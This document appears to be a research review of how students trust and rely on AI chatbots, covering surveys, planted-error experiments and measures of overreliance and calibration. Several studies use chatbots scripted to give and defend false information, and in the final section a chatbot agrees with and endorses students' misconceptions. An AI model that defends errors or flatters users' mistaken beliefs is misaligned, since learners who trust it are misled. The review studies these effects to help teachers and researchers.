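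In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two thirds of them in computer science, to rate their trust in ChatGPT for 11 tasks. Average trust was highest for summarising (3.05), explaining (3.02) and coding (3.01), and lowest for entertainment (2.22) and finding sources (2.19). Average trust in ChatGPT in general was about 3.2, higher than for any of the tasks. The general and task questions labelled the ends of the scale differently, which may explain part of the gap, but students may also think less about possible failures when they rate a chatbot as a whole.

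One computer science student trusted ChatGPT for debugging because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". Like the Porto student with the Dafny verifier, this student could check the answer. When students give chatbots high trust ratings for coding, they may partly be rating their trust in the tests they can run afterwards.

Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week gave it an average trust score of 3.43, against 2.85 for other students. Bouyzourn and Birch acknowledge that good experiences may have increased students' trust, or that students who already trusted ChatGPT may have used it more. Students who said they understood how language models work averaged 3.06, against 3.35 for those who said they didn't or weren't sure. This difference only just reached significance (p = 0.049), and the researchers didn't test what students understood. Computer science students, who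 presumably know more about the technology than most, trusted ChatGPT slightly more than other students, though not significantly. These results therefore don't establish that teaching students how models work would make them more cautious.

Bouyzourn and Birch also found that trust in ChatGPT's ability to find sources correlated more closely with overall trust (0.312) than any other task rating did, although ChatGPT was known to be weak at this task. They suggest that students were mistaking confident output for accuracy. A simpler explanation is that only the most trusting students would rely on ChatGPT for a task that most of their classmates didn't trust it to do. The correlation was only slightly higher than that for problem-solving (0.236), so the ranking could easily change in another sample.

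Trust also differs between groups of students, but not in the same direction everywhere. Saudi women averaged 2.54 on Alkhamees and colleagues' six items and Saudi men averaged 3.42, but the researchers found no significant gap in Kuwait or Jordan. They suspect that separate classes for men and women cause the Saudi gap. However, the Saudi women also felt less confident about programming and had more difficulty with English when using AI, and these differences could explain the gap too. An earlier American study found that women tended to trust AI more. Nazaretsky and colleagues also found that trust was related to gender, but men and women had almost identical scores on the distance-learner scale. Feelings about technology may matter more consistently. *Psychological Factors Influencing University Students' Trust in AI-Based Learning Assistants* reports that more anxious students tend to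 trust AI less and use it less.

Students may turn to other sources of help when the stakes are higher. Alkhamees and colleagues asked students to rank six sources of code for two imaginary competitions, one with a fairly simple task and one involving digital health. AI tools came second for the simple task, behind the student's own earlier code, and third for the health task. Code from an expert developer rose from fourth to second. The average rank of AI tools hardly changed, from 3.01 to 3.25, so the shift towards experts was larger than the shift away from AI. The health task was also more complex, so the rankings can't separate the effects of difficulty and stakes.

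### Scales of reliance

Some questionnaires ask students what they do with AI. *Perceived AI empowerment and threat in relation to university students' dependence* measured trust with six items and dependence with seven. One trust item was "I believe that AI can provide valuable support in most situations", and one dependence item was about finding tasks harder to complete without AI. With separate scales, researchers can at least find students who score high on one and low on the other. But this kind of dependence isn't quite the same as reliance, since even a student who checks every answer might agree that tasks are harder to complete without AI.

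Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, objects to measuring reliance by how often students use AI. One student may write a paragraph and ask a chatbot whether it is coherent, while another asks for the argument first and builds the paper around it. Both might say they use AI "often". Hossain surveyed 382 undergraduates at an American university, interviewed 14, and distinguished four types of reliance by how much control students kept over their ideas and how critically they evaluated the output. Strategic users, who were deliberate and critical, made up 34.3 percent, and Instrumental users made up 30.9 percent. Another 30.4 percent were Dialogic users, who could use AI heavily and still keep control of their writing. The other 4.5 percent were Dependent users, for whom AI replaced much of their own thinking.

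Students' knowledge of AI predicted which type they belonged to, and their beliefs about its value and difficulty predicted how much they relied on it. If other studies find the same, persuading students that AI is less useful might reduce how much they rely on it without making them any more critical. The Dependent group had only about 17 students, so the study provides little evidence about them.

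Strategic users scored lowest on the questions about writing outcomes. Hossain blames items of the form "I use generative AI tools to achieve X", on which anyone who achieves X without AI scores low. This criticism is convincing, but the study didn't measure the quality of students' writing independently, so it can't show that Strategic users wrote better than the others. Hossain's types also aren't based on whether the AI's advice was right, so they can't identify overreliance or underreliance.

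### What students cannot report

Alkhamees and colleagues interpret students' low agreement with the item about believing output when uncertain as healthy scepticism, and conclude that students think critically when they use AI. But the item doesn't measure whether students check the output. A student may sincerely disagree with the item and still accept a chatbot's explanation of a loop because it sounds right. Some may also give the answer they think a careful student should give, particularly if they fill in the questionnaire in class.

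Even an honest student can't report an error they never noticed. The student who divided by five and got a chatbot's approval would remember a helpful exchange, and might raise their trust rating because of it. Students also don't always report the doubts they did have. In LaCour and colleagues' first calculator experiment, far more students acted as if they distrusted the calculator than reported any doubt afterwards.

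## Measuring reliance by what students do

If researchers know beforehand which of a chatbot's answers are wrong, they can identify the errors that students missed. They count how often students act on wrong answers and reject right ones. Most of these studies use planted errors, which researchers insert into the chatbot's output.

### Three rates

*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025) describes a student's choices with three rates. Overreliance is the share of wrong recommendations that the student follows, and underreliance is the share of correct recommendations that the student rejects. Appropriate reliance is the share of all recommendations that the student correctly follows or correctly rejects.

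Suppose a chatbot gives a student 14 recommendations, of which 8 are correct and 6 are wrong:

| Recommendation | Followed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Wrong | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The student's overreliance is 4/6, or 67 percent, and their underreliance is 1/8, or 12.5 percent. They responded correctly to 9 of the 14 recommendations (7 + 2), so their appropriate reliance is 64 percent.

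Appropriate reliance depends on how often the chatbot is right as well as on the student. If a is the share of recommendations that are correct, O is overreliance and U is underreliance, then

appropriate reliance = a × (1 − U) + (1 − a) × (1 − O)

A classmate who follows everything the chatbot says has an underreliance of 0 and an overreliance of 1, so their score equals the chatbot's accuracy, a. Here that is 8/14, or 57 percent, which is lower than the student's 64 percent. But if the chatbot were right 95 percent of the time, the classmate would score 95 percent, and the student, with the same habits, would score 85 percent. Following everything scores higher once the chatbot is right more than 73 percent of the time.

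Chatbots passed that point on many kinds of coursework some time ago. Herklotz and colleagues counted 93 percent of the feedback in the Munich trial as free of errors, even though it came from the older GPT-4. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a test built on an undergraduate mechanics course, the leading models solved nearly all the problems. Average appropriate reliance could therefore rise for years just because models improve, even if students get no better at spotting mistakes.

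A measure that rewards blind trust in a good chatbot makes some sense, because a student who wants correct answers and can't tell good advice from bad will do best by accepting all of it. But a teacher usually wants to know whether the student can tell the difference. A better measure of that is the percentage of correct recommendations the student follows minus the percentage of wrong ones. The student in the example followed 87.5 percent of the correct recommendations and 66.7 percent of the wrong ones, a difference of 21 percentage points. A student who follows everything or rejects everything scores 0, and one who follows every correct recommendation and rejects every wrong one scores 100. Medical statisticians use the same calculation, called Youden's index, to assess diagnostic tests, because a test for a rare disease can be right nearly every time by declaring everyone healthy.

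*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier ways of combining how often people follow correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice, which include adding the two, taking their ratio and keeping them as a pair. Adding the two rates ranks students in the same order as subtracting the rate of following wrong advice from the rate of following correct advice, since the sum is always 100 points higher than the difference. Both following rates are still worth publishing, because a student who followed 21 percent of the correct advice and none of the wrong advice would also score 21 points on the difference but would need very different help.

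Rare errors make reliance hard to measure, and no formula solves this problem. If a chatbot is right 95 percent of the time, a student would need about 120 recommendations to encounter six wrong ones. Researchers therefore plant many errors in the recommendations.

### Fourteen programming problems

The split of eight and six comes from an experiment by Pitts and colleagues, who recruited 50 undergraduates from computing-related courses. The students all had some experience programming in Python and took part for extra credit. They solved 14 problems on topics such as loops and data structures, and could follow or ignore the chatbot's recommendation on each. The six flawed recommendations contained either a logical error, such as a wrong loop condition, or a syntax error, such as a missing parenthesis.

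The researchers prepared the recommendations in advance so that everyone would see the same ones, and shuffled the order of the problems. GPT-3.5 answered follow-up questions live, so a student who doubted a planted error and asked about it might have received either a correction or a defence of the error.

Before the task, students answered questions about their programming knowledge, their trust in AI for programming and how much they enjoy thinking problems through, which psychologists call need for cognition. Afterwards they rated this particular chatbot. The table gives the main correlations, with a dash where the result was not significant:

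| Measure | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming knowledge (before) | 0.370 | – | −0.439 |
| Confidence in programming (before) | 0.333 | – | −0.308 |
| Need for cognition (before) | 0.371 | – | −0.312 |
| General trust in AI (before) | – | – | – |
| Trust in this chatbot (after) | −0.303 | 0.441 | – |
| Satisfaction with it (after) | −0.292 | 0.348 | – |

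In the study by Pitts and colleagues, students who knew more about programming handled more recommendations correctly. The significant correlation was with underreliance, so the clearest difference is that these students rejected less good advice. None of the measures taken beforehand correlated significantly with following bad advice, so the figures don't directly support the paper's conclusion that programming knowledge protects students from accepting flawed advice. A group of 50 is small enough to hide a moderate effect, though, and knowledge may still help students reject bad advice, as it did for the statistics learners in Li and colleagues' study.

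The researchers correlated ten measures with three rates. At the usual threshold, one or two of those 30 correlations would probably be significant by chance. Under a stricter threshold that allows for this, only the two largest remain significant. These are between programming knowledge and underreliance, and between trust in the chatbot afterwards and overreliance.

The chatbot was also wrong on 43 percent of the problems, far more often than students would expect from a current model on beginners' Python. Frequent errors give people reason to become suspicious, so students may follow a larger share of wrong advice when errors are rare. On the other hand, students outside an experiment can usually run their code, which would reveal mistakes such as a missing parenthesis.

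### Whether trust comes before reliance

The correlation of 0.441 could have arisen because students who trusted the chatbot followed its bad advice, or equally well because students who followed its bad advice then rated it highly. After the task, students rated how reliable and dependable the chatbot's advice had been. Anyone who had spotted all six flawed recommendations knew that it was wrong on almost half the problems and had good reason to rate it poorly. Students who had followed all six without noticing would remember 14 helpful replies, and could rate it highly even if trust had not influenced any of their choices.

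Trust reported before the task would be better evidence that trust causes overreliance, since nothing in the task could have affected it. Its correlation with overreliance was not significant, but that is weak evidence against a link, because with 50 students the researchers would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more than 40% of the time. The first questionnaire was also about AI for programming in general, while the second was about this chatbot, so the difference between the results may be due to wording as well as timing.

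Pitts and colleagues suggest that trust and reliance reinforce each other in what they call a "false-confidence loop". A student accepts a suggestion, feels satisfied, trusts the chatbot more and checks the next suggestion less closely. Students plausibly trust a chatbot more when they don't notice its errors. Showing that this higher trust then leads them to check less requires evidence of when each change happened, which a trust rating taken only at the end can't provide.

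The experiment's existing data could provide some of that evidence. Because the order of the problems was random, some students got several good recommendations before their first bad one. If the loop exists, those students should have followed more of the bad advice that came later. In a new study, researchers could also measure trust after every problem, perhaps with McGrath and colleagues' three-item scale, and check whether trust rises before a lapse in judgement.

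A similar pattern appears in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people who used a chatbot to search for information. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, participants who trusted it more or were more familiar with it were less likely to end up with the right answer. When the first answer was right, the opposite was true. This is consistent with trust leading people to follow advice whatever its quality. Participants with more confidence, and those with more knowledge of chatbots, did better when the first answer was wrong.

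In the programming experiment, students' ratings of how readily they had accepted suggestions correlated with their actual overreliance at 0.355. Pitts and colleagues reasonably see this as partial self-awareness that teachers could build on. But the correlation accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation in overreliance between students, so questionnaire scales of reliance are a poor substitute for watching what students do.

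### Errors that mislead and errors that teach

Overreliance matters to learners mostly because it affects their work and understanding. In the 2025 statistics study by Li and colleagues, learners solved 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems correctly with planted errors and 60 to 66 percent without them. The errors therefore reduced correct answers by between 50 and 62 percent.

Learners had about a 15 percent chance of reporting an error, yet 25 to 30 percent of answers were right. Even if every successful report had led to a correct answer, reports could hardly account for that many, so some learners must have answered correctly without reporting anything, perhaps because they preferred the textbook or guessed.

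The study was a quasi-experiment, so its groups were not formed purely by random assignment, and Li and colleagues used statistical modelling to estimate the effect of the errors. Differences between the groups may explain part of the gap in accuracy, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it, since the gap was at least 30 points. Undetected errors also reduced learners' self-efficacy, their belief that they could do the work. These learners may have blamed themselves for difficulties that the chatbot had caused.

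Which learners seem most vulnerable also depends on whether one measures error reports or accuracy. According to Stevens Institute of Technology, learners with less chatbot experience and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors. Accuracy fell more among women and learners who knew less statistics beforehand. A teacher who looked only at the reports would therefore miss some of the learners the errors hurt most.

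The 15 percent can't be compared directly with the suspicion rates from the calculator experiments, because retyping or overruling a simple sum is a very different sign of doubt from reporting a false statement about a subject the student is still learning.

*When LLMs Hallucinate*, by Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, reports a result that seems to conflict with this one. In 2025 the researchers randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and gave them 12 mathematics problems on three topics. One group received accurate feedback written by a language model. Half of the second group's feedback contained errors, as did all of the third group's, and the fourth group received no feedback. Learners answered the same two questions on each topic before and after, and the researchers measured learning by the improvement in their scores.

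Learners whose feedback always contained errors improved significantly more than learners who got no feedback, and so did those with accurate feedback. The group with constant errors also spent more time on the task than the group without feedback and reported more confusion. Learners who received more errors considered the feedback less accurate, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising faulty feedback. Steinbach and colleagues think learners noticed something was wrong, spent longer on the feedback and learned from working out the problem.

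No comparable gain is reported for the learners whose feedback was wrong half the time. If their result was truly worse, a good explanation is that learners soon notice feedback that is always faulty and become wary of it, but may keep trusting feedback that is often right. Chance is also a good explanation, because with about 63 learners in each group, one group's gain can easily reach statistical significance while another's falls short, even if the true effects are similar.

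The published abstract contradicts itself on whether learners found the faulty feedback useful. It reports that the group with constant errors rated its feedback more useful than the groups with accurate or half-accurate feedback rated theirs, but also that perceived usefulness declined as errors increased. This part of the study is therefore not evidence in either direction.

The two studies are compatible, largely because they made different comparisons. Li and colleagues found that a chatbot that made errors was much worse than one that made none, while Steinbach and colleagues found that faulty feedback was better than no feedback. The second result doesn't show that errors are as good as correct explanations, because feedback that contains an error can still include several sound steps that help a learner.

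The studies also measured different things. Li and colleagues recorded performance on practice problems, and a learner who believes a false statement about variance will get the next problem on variance wrong. Steinbach and colleagues compared scores before and after a lesson, which gives a learner time to become confused and then recover. The errors were probably not equally easy to notice either. Feedback on a mathematics problem may contradict the learner's own working, while a beginner who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar statistical idea has nothing to check the reply against.

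Lower overreliance doesn't guarantee more learning either. In their 2026 follow-up, Li and colleagues found that learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Some learners may have stopped using the chatbot without putting effort into learning another way.

### Quiz conversations with real errors

*Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studied students using ChatGPT, with errors the chatbot made itself rather than errors planted by researchers. In autumn 2023, the researchers replaced the student leaders of study groups at Johns Hopkins University with a chatbot running GPT-4 for the first half hour of a session. Students could consult it while they took a short quiz in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics or public health. The researchers analysed 315 conversations, each about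 one quiz question, from 182 students.

They gave each conversation four yes-or-no labels: whether ChatGPT's reply was correct, whether it addressed what the student had asked, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was right. Adding up the published counts gives the following rates:

| ChatGPT's reply | Conversations | Student followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) |
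| Correct but irrelevant | 47 | 2 (4%) |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) |

Students ignored good advice from ChatGPT and got the question wrong on 46 of the 212 occasions when they could have made that mistake (22 percent). They followed wrong advice and got the question wrong on 13 of 56 occasions (23 percent), which is nearly the same rate. Zheng and colleagues cite the raw counts, 46 and 13, in concluding that students did not overrely on ChatGPT across the board, but students had far more chances to make the first mistake than the second.

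The rates at which these students followed good and bad advice suggest that they hardly distinguished between the two. The difference between 62 and 54 percent is 8 points, but with so few wrong replies the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −6 to 23 points. Low use can easily occur together with high overreliance, as it did here, where students followed the chatbot in only about half of the conversations but followed more than half of its wrong replies.

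Labelling errors may account for some of the blurring. The researchers had people label 30 conversations, gave a few to another model, GPT-4o, as examples, and checked its labels against the rest. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels more than 85 percent of the time. But if it misjudged whether the reply was right in a tenth of the 315 conversations, about 31 would be mislabelled, which is a lot compared with the 56 labelled as having wrong replies. Random errors of this kind bring the rates at which students followed right and wrong replies closer together, so students may have been more discerning than the table suggests.

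Following a reply can also be hard to interpret. Students still got the question right in 17 of the 30 conversations in which they followed a wrong reply. One example in the paper suggests how this could happen. ChatGPT gave the value of (1536 − 16384)/24 first as −617.00 and then as −618.67. The reply was labelled wrong because it contradicts itself, but the second figure is correct, so a student who followed the reply and used that figure would have got the right answer.

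The reverse was even more common. Students got the question wrong in 66 of the 131 conversations in which they followed correct and relevant advice. One student asked for the formula that relates heat to entropy, received it, and then divided 100 by 20 instead of 293, presumably because they hadn't converted the temperature from degrees Celsius to kelvins. The paper classes this case as following the advice, but the explanation beside it describes the student as not having followed it. Both descriptions are defensible, since the student used the formula but made a mistake in applying it.

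Zheng and colleagues also trained statistical models to predict which students would follow the chatbot. The strongest predictor was how closely the student's message resembled the quiz question. They interpret this as a sign of reliance, and it may be, but students who send the question itself also get a more definite answer to follow than students who ask for a definition. The best models were right about 78 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for always guessing that the student would follow the chatbot.

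These students were new to ChatGPT, had half an hour, and had just lost the human helpers they were used to. Nearly half used it for only one question. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often students rely on chatbots today, but it is a rare record of how students in an ordinary class responded to a chatbot's naturally occurring mistakes.

### Copying, scrolling and pausing

A student's final answer shows whether an error got through, but not where the student's attention lapsed. *The Future of Feedback* (Meyer, Köller and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 50 researchers, who thought studies relied too heavily on students' own accounts of how they use feedback. The researchers saw more promise in logs, which record when and how students work with feedback without interrupting them.

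In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in interaction logs. They recruited 77 people from two universities, and a browser extension recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. Participants used a GPT-4 chatbot for three tasks: ranking items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a 700-word scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen.

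The researchers instructed the chatbot to give false information and to defend it when challenged. They planted 11 errors for the article and 20 for the trip, such as wrong admission prices, and measured overreliance as the share that remained in each participant's final text. For the survival task, they compared the rankings each participant made with and without the chatbot to an expert ranking.

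They then cut the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and had a program group similar stretches together. Of the 154 groups it found, 54 held up in data kept back for testing, and 18 of those went with unusually high or low overreliance. Liu and colleagues describe five patterns in them:

| Behaviour | People who kept more errors | People who kept fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting (trip) | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
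| Starting the task (article, trip) | No matching pattern | Read the task closely before turning to the chatbot |
| Consulting the chatbot (survival) | Went back to its reply for each item | Read its reply, then ranked the items themselves |
| Moving around the page (article) | Scrolled broadly and pasted long passages | Made small edits in particular places |
| Pausing before asking (survival) | Hesitated, asked, then accepted the reply | No matching pattern |

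The link between pasting and keeping errors is partly built into the measure. Someone who pastes whole paragraphs into an itinerary copies many details, both true and false, while someone who writes three short lines includes few of either. Liu and colleagues counted the errors participants kept but not the correct details they left out. Their measure therefore roughly captures overreliance but not underreliance, and it can't distinguish a careful participant from one who distrusted everything or wrote very little.

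The pause is more informative about trust. These participants stopped for a while, typed a question, and then adopted the chatbot's answer. Doubt alone evidently did not protect them, because they questioned the same chatbot that had made the error, and the researchers had instructed it to defend that error. However, this pattern is based on only nine people.

None of the behaviours indicated overreliance in all three tasks. For example, frequent pasting indicated it in the trip plan, while switching back and forth to the chatbot's page indicated it in the survival task. The researchers also set time limits that made the chatbot necessary and warned participants that they might lose pay if they did not take the work seriously. A university would need to test these signals on real coursework before using them to flag students, since a student might paste a paragraph to criticise it.

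### When a reply offers no single answer to follow

All of these studies needed a way to tell whether a person had relied on the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the standard methods suit chatbots less well than older AI systems, which recommended one option from a short list. They describe three common measures.

Agreement is how often a person's final answer matches the AI's, so it can't distinguish reliance from coincidence. In the programming experiment, a student who would have written the correct loop anyway counted as following the chatbot's correct recommendation.

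Switch fraction deals with this by recording the person's own answer first and counting how often they change it to match the AI's. Weight of advice does the same for numerical estimates, as

(final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a student guesses that 40 percent of households own a car, a chatbot suggests 60 percent, and the student settles on 55, the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75.

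Zheng and colleagues object that learners often have no first answer, because they ask the chatbot in order to find one. The switch fraction can also miss reliance when students ask for feedback on finished work. The student who calculated a variance of 7.2 had a first answer, but if the chatbot approves it and the student hands it in, the answer never changes and the switch fraction records no reliance. Yet the student has relied on the chatbot's judgment and will lose marks for it. The measure therefore misses cases in which the chatbot affirms a mistake, which are the errors students find hardest to detect.

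Ibrahim and colleagues raise three wider difficulties. A conversation has no single moment of decision, and an early reply can shape everything the student asks later. A reply may be partly right, so a student might accept its argument but reject its conclusion. Many requests, such as those for career advice, also have no agreed correct answer against which to judge the student's choice. An essay plan has all three problems. A student might take its structure, drop two of its claims and rewrite the rest, which can't be recorded simply as "followed" or "rejected".

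For writing, they propose measuring how far the final text differs from the chatbot's in wording and meaning, sentence by sentence and paragraph by paragraph. For longer conversations, they would track how much of each reply the student adopts over time. They also recommend recording whether people open sources or ask follow-up questions, since someone who relies heavily on a chatbot and checks nothing may be overrelying even if the answers are right. These measures would describe reliance in much more detail, but a close match between the final text and the chatbot's draft shows only that the student kept the draft, perhaps after checking every line.

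They also propose judging reliance by its outcome. A person overrelies if they rely on the chatbot and don't achieve what they wanted, and underrelies if they fail without it but would have succeeded by relying on it. This works for tasks with no correct answer, but it can count failures with other causes as overreliance. In the Johns Hopkins quizzes, it would count 80 conversations as overreliance, although the chatbot's advice was correct and relevant in 66 of them. The student who divided by 20 needed help with units, which a warning to trust the chatbot less would not have provided.

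Which outcome researchers choose matters as much as how they measure reliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance* recommends waiting days or weeks to measure outcomes when the consequences take that long to appear, as they often do for students. *TrussTutor-Bench* cites a randomised trial of nearly a thousand high-school students in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved their results on practice problems but lowered their scores by 17 percent on a later exam taken without it. Researchers who measured only the practice sessions would have concluded that relying on GPT-4 helped the students.

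## When trust matches reliability

Students who follow a chatbot's wrong advice may trust it too much, and those who reject its good advice may trust it too little. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People who trust a system beyond its capability tend to rely on it where it will fail them (Lee and See's "misuse"), and people who trust it too little tend to reject help they could have used (their "disuse").

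Trust is calibrated when it matches a system's capability, so a trust score alone can't show calibration. The computer science students in Alkhamees and colleagues' survey averaged 3.11 out of 5, but nobody measured how reliable the AI was on their work, so their trust might have been too high, too low or about right. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) similarly criticizes much research on trust in AI for recording a single general rating. To measure calibration, researchers need repeated ratings that they can compare with the system's performance on particular cases.

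### Right overall and wrong on every topic

Lee and See also describe the resolution and specificity of trust. Trust has high resolution if it changes when the system's capability changes. It has high specificity if it attaches to a particular function, or to how the system is working at a particular time, rather than to the system as a whole. Both are hard to achieve with a chatbot because students type every kind of request into the same box.

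Suppose a student expects a chatbot to be right 80 percent of the time, whatever they ask. In a statistics course, they ask equally often for explanations, checks on calculations and page references:

| Request | Student expects | Chatbot is right | Student's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a concept | 80% | 98% | 18 points too low |
| Checking a calculation | 80% | 92% | 12 points too low |
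| Giving a page reference | 80% | 50% | 30 points too high |
| All requests | 80% | 80% | Exactly right |

The student is right about the chatbot overall but wrong by an average of 20 points on the individual topics, which matters when they decide what to check. If they check anything they think has less than a 90 percent chance of being right, they will check everything and waste time on explanations and calculations. If their limit is 75 percent, they will check nothing, and half of their page references will be wrong. A general warning to trust the chatbot less could only move them from checking nothing to checking everything.

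Trust can also match reliability by luck. A student who expects every system to be right 80 percent of the time would be correct about a system with that accuracy, but would still expect 80 percent after an update made it worse. Under Jacovi and colleagues' test, trust is warranted only if it would change when the system did. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers typically test for appropriate trust in the same way, by changing how trustworthy a system is and measuring how much people rely on it. Much of the evidence on calibrated trust is therefore evidence about reliance.

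### How trust carries over between tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people adjust their trust when the same AI is good at one task and bad at another. The researchers gave 240 American adults ten questions each on grammar, travel planning and the content of pictures. Participants could answer a question themselves or let the AI answer it. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on pictures. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

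Participants carried part of their old estimate over to each new task. A final estimate 10 points higher on one task was associated with a first estimate about 3 points higher on the next. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as a departure from rationality, but that standard seems too strict. A student who has seen a chatbot fail at fractions has some reason to be careful with its statistics. Carry-over becomes a problem when it persists despite evidence about the new task.

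The researchers compared participants' changes of mind with Bayes' rule, which says how far new evidence should shift a belief. Suppose someone expects a share p of answers to be right, and holds that expectation as firmly as if they had already seen S answers. After c right answers and f wrong ones, they should expect a share of

(S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Someone who expects an AI to be right 80 percent of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it answer eight of ten questions correctly, should lower that estimate to 8/14, or 57 percent, after seeing four wrong answers. Participants moved about half as far as they should have, which in this example would leave them at 69 percent. Those who thought the AI was more accurate let it answer more often.

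*The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of the data by the same researchers, found that this average combines two different responses. Participants left their estimate unchanged after 67.3 percent of the questions, but when they did change it, they moved it nearly as far as Bayes' rule required. An unchanged estimate may only mean that someone didn't bother to adjust a slider by two points. But even participants who changed their estimate at least once were wrong by an average of 21 points at the end of a task, compared with about 30 at the start. By then they had seen the correct answer ten times in a row, far more feedback than most students get on a chatbot's replies.

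### Why feedback matters

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on whether people can calibrate their trust without being told the correct answer after they decide. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

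The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer. Some experiments also had a mixed assistant that was right half the time. In the fifth conversation, every assistant disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants switched to the assistant's answer in that last conversation:

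| Experiment | Feedback given? | Average confidence beforehand | After a helpful record | After a mixed record | After an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |

Experiment 3 gives the best evidence on feedback, because the researchers randomly assigned its 420 undergraduates to receive feedback or not. With feedback, participants followed the helpful assistant far more often than the unhelpful one. Participants without feedback, who never saw the correct answers, followed the unhelpful assistant slightly more often, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.35).

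The last question in Experiment 3 was one that the participant had already answered correctly and with great confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Of the participants whose assistant had been helpful until then, 67 percent followed it and gave up a right answer. Their trust was based on its record, as calibrated trust should be, and this made them vulnerable to its first mistake. They had some reason to doubt themselves, though, because 45 percent of the answers participants gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

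The 61 percent of participants in Experiment 1 who switched to the assistant's answer are harder to excuse, because they had just watched it fail four times. When a question has two options, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, since people can choose the option the adviser didn't pick. The participants were unsure of their own answers, but the researchers estimated that only about 40 percent would have switched by chance.

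In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the assistant disagreed with people who received no feedback, they accepted 81 percent of its true answers and 48 percent of its false ones. They apparently doubted some answers without concluding that the assistant was unreliable. Trust also started high, with people in Experiment 4 adopting the AI's answer in 83 percent of the first conversations in which it disagreed with them. Feedback therefore had more room to lower trust than to raise it.

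### When marks arrive late or never

Participants in the feedback groups learned the correct answer immediately after each decision. A student who hands in a variance of 7.2 may get the assignment back three weeks later with a single mark, which also reflects mistakes unrelated to the chatbot. By then they may not remember which step the chatbot approved. If nobody marks the work, they may never learn whether the answer was right. Most take-home work therefore resembles the experiments without feedback. Programming exercises with automatic tests and textbook problems with printed answers are closer to the experiments with feedback.

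The comparison with coursework is imperfect. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for correct answers and told participants not to look anything up, whereas students have marks at stake and can open a textbook. They also designed the unhelpful assistant to be wrong every time. Current chatbots are usually right on ordinary coursework, so students see few errors to learn from. If a chatbot is right 90 percent of the time on a topic, a student who checks ten answers will find no mistakes about 35 percent of the time. That student could easily conclude that the chatbot is as reliable on this topic as on one where it is right 98 percent of the time.

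Teachers could provide the missing feedback by having a class mark a chatbot's answers to past exam questions, topic by topic, against published solutions. Mahmoud (2026), in *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*, recommends something similar for programmers. Students would repeatedly judge output that is correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong, using independent evidence such as tests and documentation. This is a sensible use of Jones and colleagues' findings, but their experiments can't show whether calibration learned in one lesson would last through a term.

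### The agreeable chatbot

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a chatbot agrees too readily. They asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to improve two programs, each with four planted errors. Each student used one chatbot for the first program and another for the second. A hidden language model compared the student's messages with the solutions and listed any misconceptions. One chatbot then endorsed those misconceptions, and the other corrected them. The researchers designed the two to behave alike when the student had no misconception.

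Students relied on both chatbots to a similar degree. But they followed unhelpful advice in 47.4 percent of their interactions with the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3 percent with the other, and their programs performed worse with the agreeable one. They still rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71 percent said they noticed no difference.

Part of this result follows from the design. The agreeable chatbot gave more bad advice, so students who relied on both chatbots equally were bound to follow more bad advice from that one. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of an agreeable manner from the effect of wrong content. It does show that the students in this small group didn't adjust their trust to a large difference in reliability.

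An agreeable chatbot's mistakes are hard to notice because they match the student's own. A student who tests it on material they already know will find it excellent. It would correctly confirm that the five parcels have a mean of 5 kilograms and that the squared distances add up to 36, and then wrongly confirm the division by five. If the student instead asked "What should I divide by?", the chatbot would have no mistaken belief to agree with.

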